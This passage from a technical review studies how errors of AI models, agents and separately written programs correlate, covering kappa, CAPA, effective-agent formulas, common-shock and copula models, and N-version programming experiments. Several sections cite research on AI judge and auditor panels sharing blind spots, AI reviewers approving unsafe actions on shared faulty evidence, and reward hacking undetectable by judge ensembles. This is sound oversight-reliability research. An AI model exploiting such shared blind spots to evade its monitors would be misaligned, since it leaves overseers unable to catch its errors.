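This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to whether answers are right or wrong. In the example with 1,000 inputs, c_obs is (60 + 760) / 1,000 = 82% and c_exp is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74%, so κ is 0.31. In all three of their main experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three.

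κ and φ are equal when two systems have the same error rate. When the rates differ, κ has an even lower maximum than φ, and for rates of 1% and 10% it can't exceed 0.17. In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues write that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". They also warn that κ becomes unstable when both systems are very accurate, because its denominator is then close to zero.

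Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, modified it to create CAPA, which distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. CAPA uses the same formula as κ but changes both inputs.

1. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. The result is then averaged over all questions.
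2. The expected agreement describes two independent models. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, they agree on it with probability a × b. They are both wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and in that case they agree with probability 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of options.

If only the chosen answers are available, a researcher can give each one a probability of 1. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and both get the same 50 wrong. Both φ and error consistency are 1, whichever wrong options they choose. If the models always choose the same wrong option, CAPA is also 1. If they always choose different wrong options, the observed agreement is 50%, the expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 33%, and CAPA is 0.25.

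When CAPA is calculated from probabilities, it can be 0 even for two exact copies of a model. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every two-option question, the observed and expected agreement between two copies are both 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so their CAPA is 0. This is the right result if each copy draws its answers at random, since the draws are then independent. If both copies always give their most probable answer, however, they will never differ, and CAPA calculated from the chosen answers is the better measure.

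The last column of the next table gives values for the systems with error rates of 1% and 10%, where the less accurate system fails whenever the more accurate one does. The CAPA value is calculated from the chosen answers, assuming four options per question.

| Measure | What it adjusts for | Do two different wrong answers count as agreement? | Value when a 1% system shares every failure with a 10% system |
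|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Joint failures expected by chance, but its maximum depends on the error rates | Yes | 0.30 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | Both error rates, if the hidden strains are normal | Yes | 1 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Omits questions that either system got right | No | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Error consistency | Agreement expected from the two accuracies, but its maximum depends on them | Yes | 0.17 |
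| CAPA | Agreement expected from the accuracies and the number of options | No | 0.08 to 0.17 |

### The effective number of agents

The effective number of agents, n_eff, summarizes these correlations for a whole population. Its derivation assumes k agents that each fail with probability p, with the same φ for every pair. It uses the share of agents that fail on a given input, which is the average of that input's row in the failure matrix. The derivation has four steps.

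1. A single agent's entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p).
2. The variance of the row's sum is k of these variances plus a covariance of φ × p(1 − p) for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of agents.
3. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, which is p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)φ). Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use this expression to explain why adding agents to a vote may not make it more reliable.
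4. If n agents were independent, the variance of their average would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the effective number.

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The denominator is what the statistician Leslie Kish called the design effect in a 1965 book on surveys. Interviewing five members of one household provides less information than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together often give similar answers. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the survey's estimate.

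As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ and never exceeds it.

| φ | 3 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a φ of 0.4, nine agents are equivalent to about two independent agents, and adding another 91 raises the effective number by about a third of an agent.

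In real data φ differs from pair to pair, so researchers use the mean over all pairs. The formula remains exact if the agents have the same error rate, because only the sum of the covariances enters step 2. If their error rates differ, it is an approximation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to panels of language models that judge text, and argues against using kappa in it because kappa mixes up how common errors are with how dependent they are. Geirhos and colleagues left the ordinary correlation out of their own study because, they say, it does not suit the measurement of agreement. These positions are compatible, because the derivation needs covariances, so φ belongs in the formula even if another measure describes the similarity of two systems better. At an error rate of 1%, a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a φ of 0.12. For nine agents,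 the formula gives an effective number of 4.6 with φ, but would give 1.8 with the tetrachoric correlation.

The design effect is useful for comparing AI systems. If ten models each judge which of two systems gave the better answer to each of 100 questions, treating the result as 1,000 independent votes exaggerates the evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeatedly drew such sets of 100 questions from a single category. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between the systems in 79% of the sets, while one that counted each question as a single observation found a difference in only 52%.

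### Versions based on eigenvalues

Kohli also calculates a second version of n_eff for populations in which some pairs have much higher correlations than others. It starts from the correlation matrix R, a table that gives φ for every pair of agents and has 1s on its diagonal. The largest eigenvalue of R, written λ_max, measures how much of the variation in failures falls along a single pattern. If all the agents are independent, λ_max is 1, and if they are all identical, it is k. The second version is

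n_eff = k / λ_max

When every pair has the same φ, λ_max is 1 + (k − 1)φ and the two versions agree. Otherwise the eigenvalue version is never higher than the first version, and it can be much lower. Suppose five of ten agents are identical and the other five are independent of them and of one another. The mean φ is 0.22, so the first version gives 3.3. But λ_max is 5, because of the five identical agents, so the eigenvalue version gives 2. The figure of 3.3 correctly describes the average of all ten agents, but 2 is more useful as a warning that a large group of them err together.

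Hossain and colleagues report another eigenvalue measure, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For nine agents with a φ of 0.4 between every pair, the two versions above both give 2.1 and this one gives 3.9, so a published "effective number" is hard to interpret without its formula.

### Unequal shares

The formulas so far give each agent the same weight. In practice, one model may handle far more tasks than another. If agent i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is p(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ × wⱼ × φᵢⱼ over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself. In matrix notation this sum is w'Rw, so

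n_eff = 1 / (w'Rw)

With equal weights, this reduces to Kish's formula.

Suppose 1,000 agents run on three models, with 600 on the first, 300 on the second and 100 on the third. Suppose also that φ is 0.8 for two agents on the same model and 0.4 for two on different models. The probability that two randomly chosen agents share a model is about 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The average correlation is therefore about 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.4 = 0.58, and n_eff is 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7.

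| Population of 1,000 agents | n_eff |
|---|---|
| All on one model | 1.2 |
| Three models, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% | 1.7 |
| Three models, equal shares | 1.9 |
| 100 models, equal shares | 2.5 |
| Three models, shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, but φ of 0.2 between models | 2.1 |

Equalising the three models' market shares raises the effective number of agents (n_eff) less than halving the correlation between their errors does. Even with 100 equally popular models, n_eff can't exceed 2.5, because the correlation between any two of them is still 0.4. A regulator who looked only at market shares would miss the effect of correlation.

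If each of the 1,000 agents has an error rate of 5% and they fail independently, the share that fails on a given task has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so on nearly every task between 3% and 7% of the agents fail. With an n_eff of 1.7, the standard deviation is 17 points. The average is still 5%, so there must be many tasks on which hardly any agents fail and a few on which a large share do.

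### Limits of the effective number

The formula requires correlations between errors, not between answers. Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, had five models vote on whether software packages involve cryptography. They estimated the design effect by dividing the observed variance in the number of yes votes by the variance expected from independent votes, and concluded that the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But models also vote alike when they are right, so five perfect models would have an n_eff of 1 by this method. The estimate of 1.6 therefore reflects both shared mistakes and shared knowledge, and the value for errors alone could be quite different.

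The result also depends on the inputs in the test. Hossain and colleagues obtained values from 2.9 to 3.5 for the same ten judges on three datasets. In principle, the effect can be much larger. The next table illustrates this by varying the share of hard inputs in the earlier two-difficulty example, where agents fail with probability 0.5 on hard inputs and 0.01 on easy ones. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, φ is the variance of the difficulty divided by p(1 − p).

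| Share of hard inputs in the test | φ | n_eff of nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 9 |

The agents are the same in every row and have no shared flaw. Their n_eff is nine if the test has only hard inputs and about two if a tenth of the inputs are hard. A benchmark designer can therefore raise or lower n_eff by removing easy questions, without changing any model.

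Kohli tests whether question difficulty explains his judges' correlated errors by shuffling each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which removes any other link between the judges. The mean correlation (φ) fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so he concludes that difficulty can't explain most of it. But he measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed about a question, and he sorted the questions into only a few levels. Questions on which people agree may still be hard for language models, and he would then be wrongly attributing correlation caused by difficulty to dependence between the judges.

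n_eff measures only the spread of an average. The error rate p cancels out in the derivation, so nine excellent agents and nine poor ones can have the same n_eff. Hossain and colleagues warn that n_eff does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In one of their comparisons, three strong judges had less than half the n_eff of a mixed panel of eleven, but their majority vote was right more often (93.3% versus 91.5%). They also found that errors confined to a minority of judges can lower the average correlation while making majority decisions worse.

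A population with an n_eff of 2 can fail completely at a different rate than two independent agents would. With 10% hard inputs, the nine agents in the table all fail on 0.02% of inputs, whereas two independent agents with the same error rate would both fail on 0.35%.

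## Why pairwise correlation cannot give the systemic failure rate

A better formula for the effective number of agents (n_eff) still would not predict how often a whole population fails (S), because it would rely on φ, which describes two agents at a time. For two agents, S is the rate at which both fail, so φ and the two error rates determine it exactly. But populations of three or more agents can have the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations and still have very different values of S. Theorists nevertheless often use one correlation to represent all the dependence between agents, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) does to keep its equations tractable.

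### Three uncorrelated agents

Suppose three agents each fail on 10% of inputs and φ is zero for every pair. If the agents are fully independent, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of inputs. But zero correlation in every pair doesn't guarantee full independence. The next table gives the probability of each possible outcome under independence, then changes each one by the same small amount, δ.

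| Outcome | Number of such outcomes | Probability of each under independence | Probability of each after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents fail | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% + δ |
| Two particular agents fail | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% − δ |
| One particular agent fails | 3 | 8.1% | 8.1% + δ |
| No agent fails | 1 | 72.9% | 72.9% − δ |

The change leaves everything that φ depends on as it was.

1. The probabilities still add up to 100%, because δ − 3δ + 3δ − δ = 0.
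2. Agents A and B fail together in two outcomes: when all three agents fail, and when only A and B do. One of these gains δ and the other loses δ, so the pair's joint failure rate stays at 1%. The same is true of the other pairs.
3. Agent A fails in four outcomes. Two of them gain δ (all three fail, or A fails alone) and two lose δ (A fails with B only, or with C only), so A's error rate stays at 10%.

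Since no probability can be negative, δ can range from −0.1% to 0.9%, so S can range from 0 to 1%. Across this range, n_eff is always 3. The next table compares the two extremes with independence for 1,000 inputs.

| | Lowest S | Independence | Highest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents fail | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Exactly two fail | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Exactly one fails | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| No agent fails | 730 | 729 | 720 |
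| A majority vote is wrong | 30 | 28 | 10 |

The majority vote is most reliable in the population with the most systemic failures. Someone who needs only one working agent would therefore want the first population, while someone who takes a majority vote would want the last, and φ cannot help either of them choose.

Other pairwise measures cannot give the systemic failure rate either. The tetrachoric correlation, Cole's coefficient and error consistency are all computed from each pair's two-by-two table, and those tables are identical in all three populations. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a starker example, in which three agents each fail half the time, every pair is uncorrelated, and S can be either 0 or 25%. Chen acknowledges that the mathematics is old. In *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) note that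 the probability theorist William Feller credited Bernstein with one of the earliest examples of three variables that are pairwise but not jointly independent.

The same method gives the possible range of S when the agents are correlated. The next table again uses three agents with error rates of 10%.

| φ for every pair | n_eff | Lowest possible S | Highest possible S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.0% |
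| 0.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0 | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.4% | 8.2% |

The highest possible S equals the rate at which a pair fails together, because three agents can't all fail more often than two of them do. Systemic failures are guaranteed to occur only when φ exceeds about 0.44.

Estimates of S from pairwise correlation can be even further off in larger populations. Ten independent agents with error rates of 10% would all fail on one input in ten billion. But suppose that all ten fail on 1% of inputs, exactly one fails on 90%, and none fail on the remaining 9%. If the single failures are spread evenly across the agents, each agent still has an error rate of 10%, φ is still zero for every pair and n_eff is still 10, yet S is 100 million times its baseline. Data on larger groups of agents wouldn't fully solve the problem. With four agents, the same pattern of adding and subtracting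 δ changes S without changing the joint distribution of failures for any three of them.

### The common-shock model

Real agents are unlikely to take turns failing as those ten do. A more realistic way for S to exceed what φ suggests is the common-shock model. With probability π, something makes all the agents fail together. Otherwise, each agent fails independently with probability r. For k agents, this gives

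error rate: p = π + (1 − π) × r

systemic failure rate: S = π + (1 − π) × rᵏ

error correlation: φ = π × (1 − r) / p

Suppose π is 1%, r is 4% and there are 20 agents. Each agent's error rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 4.96%, φ is 0.01 × 0.96 / 0.0496 = 0.19, and n_eff is about 4.3. If the population behaved like 4.3 independent agents, S would be 0.0496 to the power of 4.3, or about 3 in a million. The true value is about 1 in 100, more than 3,000 times as high, so n_eff does not show how often all 20 agents fail on the same input.

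Safety engineers have long used a similar model for redundant equipment. Its main quantity is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group. In the example, this is π/p, or about 20%. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts typical beta factors at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment and uses 20% to represent poorly separated components.

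Even a beta factor at the low end of that range could matter a lot for AI agents. Suppose 20 agents have error rates of 5% and a beta factor of 1%. φ is then just under 0.01 and n_eff is about 17, so the population seems almost perfectly diverse. But all 20 agents fail together on one input in 2,000, whereas 17 independent agents would practically never all fail.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to AI auditors that check other AI agents. It shows that if all the auditors share a component with the agent they check, adding more of them cannot reduce the rate of missed faults below π, but adding an auditor without that component can. In the example with 20 agents, adding a thousand more that are exposed to the same shock would leave S at 1%, but adding one unexposed agent with an independent error rate of 10% would reduce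 it to 0.1%.

The shock can also come from outside the model, such as from shared evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers that approve an action if two of them agree. When all three received the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Changing only the model labels reduced this to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The simulation's designers chose how faults would spread, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is in practice.

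Working backwards from φ to π is valid only if the common-shock model is correct. Under that model, an error rate of 4.96% and a φ of 0.19 give a π of 1%. As Ghanem and Al-Bander note, however, hard inputs can also correlate the errors of reviewers that share no components, and a different model could give a very different S from the same data.

### The Gaussian copula

One such model is the Gaussian copula. A copula joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution, which lets researchers set each agent's error rate independently of how strongly the agents' errors are linked. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses a Gaussian copula to describe language models' errors.

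Their model extends the hidden strains and thresholds behind the tetrachoric correlation from two systems to any number. In the simplest version, every pair has the same tetrachoric correlation, ρ, and

strain on agent i = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξᵢ

U is a factor that all the agents share. It has one value for each input, and a high value makes the input hard for every agent. ξᵢ is random variation specific to agent i on that input. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For any given U, the agents fail independently, so all the dependence between them comes from U.

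Turkmen and colleagues use this version to find out how accurate a vote can become as more agents join. If each agent has an error rate p below 50%, the error rate of even the best possible vote never falls below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. With an error rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5, for example, the limit is about 12%.

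The proof starts by fixing U. As the number of agents grows, the share that fail approaches each agent's probability of failing at that U. A majority vote among very many agents is therefore wrong whenever U is high enough to push this probability above 50%. The formula gives the chance of such a U, which doesn't depend on the number of agents.

They also checked whether the copula describes real errors, this time with a separate correlation for each pair of models. They asked 12 models 8,366 true/false questions about medicine and 13 models 10,000 questions on many subjects. The copula closely predicted how often any given number of models would be wrong at once, and they concluded that it is a suitable model of language models' errors.

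### Why more agents drive S to zero in one model but not the other

The limit Turkmen and colleagues derived applies to votes, not to S. Suppose an input has a U high enough that each agent fails on it with probability 0.9. A vote among 1,000 agents will almost certainly be wrong, even though some of the agents will almost certainly be right.

Chen's reply to their paper builds on this difference. In the Gaussian copula, every agent has some chance of success no matter how high U is, so S falls towards zero as the number of agents grows. A common shock makes every agent fail, so S never falls below π. The next table gives the number of systemic failures per million inputs under each model, for agents with an error rate of 4.96% and a φ of 0.19, which corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.48.

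| Number of agents | Common shock | Gaussian copula | n_eff independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,600 | 11,600 | 6,500 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 54 | 3 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.3 |

The common-shock model and the copula give identical results for two agents because both match the same pairwise data. They also give similar error rates for a majority vote among a very large number of agents, 1% for the common-shock model and 0.9% for the copula. But their values of S for 100 agents differ by a factor of more than 5,000. A model of dependence can therefore be accurate for majority votes but badly wrong about complete failure.

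This may partly explain why the evidence on the copula seems to conflict. Chen tested 67 models and found that complete failures on open-ended mathematics were more common than the copula predicts. Turkmen and colleagues tested far fewer models, on true/false questions, and found a good fit. They also compared whole distributions, in which a small surplus of complete failures is easy to miss.

### Lower tail dependence

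The usual explanation for the copula's underestimate is that it has no lower tail dependence. To define this, take two agents and make both more and more reliable while keeping the copula the same. Lower tail dependence is the value that the probability of one agent failing, given that the other has failed, approaches as both error rates approach zero. (The name comes from a convention in which failures lie at the low end of the hidden scale.)

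Under a Gaussian copula with ρ below 1, the probability that one agent fails given that another has failed approaches zero as their error rates approach zero. With a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5, when one agent fails, the other also fails 67% of the time if their error rates are 50%, but only 32% of the time if the rates are 10%, and 13% if they are 1%. If a common shock caused a fixed share of failures, this probability would not approach zero.

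It would be natural to conclude that a copula with lower tail dependence would predict S correctly. Chen tested this idea by simulating errors from a Clayton copula, which has lower tail dependence, and checking how far a Gaussian model fitted to them underestimated S. For 53 agents, the Gaussian prediction was too low by a factor of 4.0 when the tail dependence was 0.71, but only by a factor of 2.6 when it was 0.84. If tail dependence were the cause, the gap should have widened. In a separate simulation, a shock that made every agent fail on 5% of inputs produced a gap of more than ten million. (The simulations seem to have used φ where the Gaussian model needs the tetrachoric correlation, which exaggerates such gaps, so the contrast is more informative than the exact figures.)

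The example in the table leads to the same conclusion. A Clayton copula with the same error rate and φ has a lower-tail dependence of 0.13, but it gives only about 25 systemic failures per million inputs for 20 agents and 0.2 for 100, fewer than the Gaussian copula gives.

Lower tail dependence describes two agents whose errors become rarer, while the problem here concerns many agents whose error rates stay the same. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, k agents all fail on an input of difficulty θ with probability θᵏ, so the expected value of S is E[θᵏ]. As k grows, θᵏ approaches zero for every input with a difficulty below 1 but stays at 1 for inputs with a difficulty of exactly 1, which every agent fails. Adding agents therefore lowers the expected value of S toward the share of inputs with a difficulty of 1, but never below it. That share is π in the common-shock model and zero in both copulas.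 The error rate and φ determine only the mean and variance of the difficulty, which do not fix this share.

Chen calls this share a common-mode atom and attributes the surplus of complete failures in real data to it. A test on a limited number of models can't quite establish this. If an input had a difficulty of 0.99, all the agents would fail on it 82% of the time in a group of 20 and 51% of the time in a group of 67, so researchers could easily mistake it for an input that no agent can handle. The surplus is good evidence that some inputs cause nearly every agent to fail, but not that S would stay the same however many agents were added.

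### Counting S directly

Since pairwise data can't determine S, researchers need to calculate it from the full failure matrix. This usually requires no extra testing, because anyone who has tested all the agents on the same inputs to calculate φ already has the matrix. If only pairwise results are available, the lowest joint failure rate of any pair is an upper limit on S.

It also seems useful to compute S for random groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20 agents from the same matrix. If S soon stops falling with group size, as in the common-shock column of the table, adding similar agents will probably not help, but if it keeps falling, more agents may still be worthwhile.

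Counting S requires an independent way to tell whether an answer is right, because agents can all agree on a wrong answer just as they can on a right one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the scores of a panel of AI judges can't reveal an error that all the judges share. When failures are rare, the count may also be too small to give a precise estimate.

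### The limit on choosing among the agents' answers

S also limits what an organisation can gain by combining agents. Chen shows that no method that picks one of the agents' answers can be right more than 1 − S of the time, because when every answer is wrong, any pick is wrong. The bound applies to majority votes, to routers (programs that choose a model for each query) and to cascades, which query a cheap model first and use a more expensive one if the first model's confidence seems low. Chen notes that the limit was already known from earlier work on combining classifiers.

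A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, would reach the bound. A selector can therefore improve on the best agent's accuracy by at most that agent's error rate minus S. In the earlier example, where three systems have error rates of 10%, 10% and 20% and S is 4%, the maximum gain is 6 percentage points. Someone who assumed independent failures would expect an S of 0.2% and a gain of up to 9.8 points.

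Real methods can fall far short of the bound. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted. A low S means that at least one model usually gives the right answer, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can identify that answer.

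The component that combines the answers may also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives it a separate failure probability in a model of three agents with a majority vote, and points out that adding agents can't remove this risk.

Making one agent more accurate can lower the bound. *SpecLook* (2026) reports an example with two models that answer questions about images. Giving both models the same view of an image reduced the second model's error rate from 18.7% to 15.5%. But φ rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the share of questions both models got wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points, so a perfect selector would have done slightly worse.

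The bound doesn't apply to a method that can produce a new answer. If three agents estimate a quantity as 90, 95 and 118 and the true value is 101, all three are wrong but their average is right. A model that reads several flawed drafts may also write a correct one. The subtitle of Chen's paper includes mixture-of-agents systems, which often combine drafts in this way, but the proof covers them only if their final answer is one of the original answers. A method outside the bound can still fail, because the model that writes the final answer may share a component with the models that wrote the drafts, and a common shock may then affect it too.

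Agents that discuss a question and revise their answers can also do better than the bound set by S on their first answers. If the group then picks one of the revised answers, the bound applies again, with S computed from those answers.

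## Controlled experiments on what makes systems fail together

A failure matrix records which systems fail on the same inputs, but not why. An experiment can separate the possible causes if the researcher varies what the systems share and keeps everything else the same.

### Programs written separately to one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programmers who work separately make mistakes independently of one another. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had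 to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from that of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and the average error rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

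| Number of programs that failed on the input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

No input caused more than eight programs to fail, so S for the whole population was zero. But in some smaller groups, failures overlapped as much as the programs' error rates allowed. Programs 12 and 14 failed on all 71 inputs that program 7 failed on, so S for these three programs is 71 in a million, while the independence baseline is about 4 in 100 billion. Program 7 came from Virginia and the other two from California, so a shared classroom can't explain the overlap.

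The data also include a real case of a low φ despite a large overlap. Program 25 shared 94 of its 97 failures with program 3, but φ for the pair is only 0.20 because program 3 failed 2,297 times.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification. The student programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are difficult for everyone.

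Every program in the experiment had the same specification, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much the specification contributed to shared failures. The experiment does show that having separate authors was not enough to make these programs fail independently.

### The dispute over the experiment

Engineers were already using separately written programs in aircraft and railway signalling. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique at UCLA, and three of his former students strongly criticized the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

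One complaint was that the programs were classroom exercises and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson reply that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance test. They add that the programs' average error rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, but concede that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

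The critics also said that their own experiments had produced different results. In one, the UCLA team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson answer that this counts faults instead of joint failures, and that quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also point out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

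A third disagreement concerned the definition of failure. The critics held that a voting system fails only if a majority of programs give the same wrong output, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority were wrong, even if their outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a correct output has still failed to do its job, and that a finer-grained vote gave identical results. The better definition seems to depend on whether the system can stop safely. In a Swedish railway system they describe, the signals turn red when two programs disagree, so different wrong answers do little harm, but many other systems have no safe way to stop.

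The best answer to the critics is a NASA-led replication, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and Knight and Leveson say that the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The co-authors included Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. Knight and Leveson accept, however, that their own result covers one small program and may not extend to others.

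They also never claimed that redundancy was useless. A majority vote among three of their programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, roughly one-seventeenth of the average for single programs, so voting removed about 94% of failures. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, removing 99.8% of failures.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

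In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

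The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Changing the programming language didn't prevent shared failures, since at least two programs in each language failed on the same 419 inputs. Among pairs for which φ could be calculated, φ was exactly 1 for 55% of those from different agents and 65% of those from the same agent.

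The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. The voting results imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If so, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios contain at least two of those programs, and the average trio fails 131 times, as Ron and colleagues observed. Voting among three programs therefore either eliminates almost all failures or still fails on those 419 inputs, depending on which programs are in the trio.

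This experiment can't separate the effects of the agent and the model, because most of the agents ran only their own developer's models. It also has only one program for each combination. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, varied the model, language and prompt style separately. They asked 12 models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompt styles, five times for each combination. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. The next table shows the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent.

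| What the programs in a vote have in common | Vote among 3 | Vote among 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Any combination | 43% | 44% |

Sharing a model clearly does the most to make systems fail together, while sharing a style of prompt has almost no effect. A company that runs one model with several different prompts should therefore not expect the equivalent of several independent programmers.

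A vote among five programs from the same model was fully correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed models, even though single-model groups gained less from voting. The single-model groups had a higher success rate before voting, probably because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of these groups.

Nogueira and colleagues also report more overlap on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. But the score equals φ × √(n − 1), where n is the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. At least part of the rise therefore comes from the larger number of tests.

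### Sharing training data

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems built from the same components will fail the same people more often. They first tested it with training data, comparing models that all trained on the same sample of people with models that each trained on a separate sample. All the samples were the same size and came from the same source, so the comparison isolates the effect of sharing data.

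They used three datasets in which several facts are known about each person, and trained a separate model to predict each fact.

| Dataset | People or contracts | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether a loan was good or bad, and whether it exceeded 2,000 |
| US Census survey | 3.6 million | Employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance |
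| US law students | 21,790 | Passing the bar exam, and having above-average grades |

A systemic failure in the census data is a person for whom the models mispredict all three of employment, income and insurance. This differs somewhat from the case of a job applicant whom several employers assess for the same kind of work.

Bommasani and colleagues repeated each comparison 25 times with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Models that shared a training sample generally had a higher homogenization ratio (S divided by its independence baseline). Their error rates were nearly identical to those of models trained on separate samples, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect.

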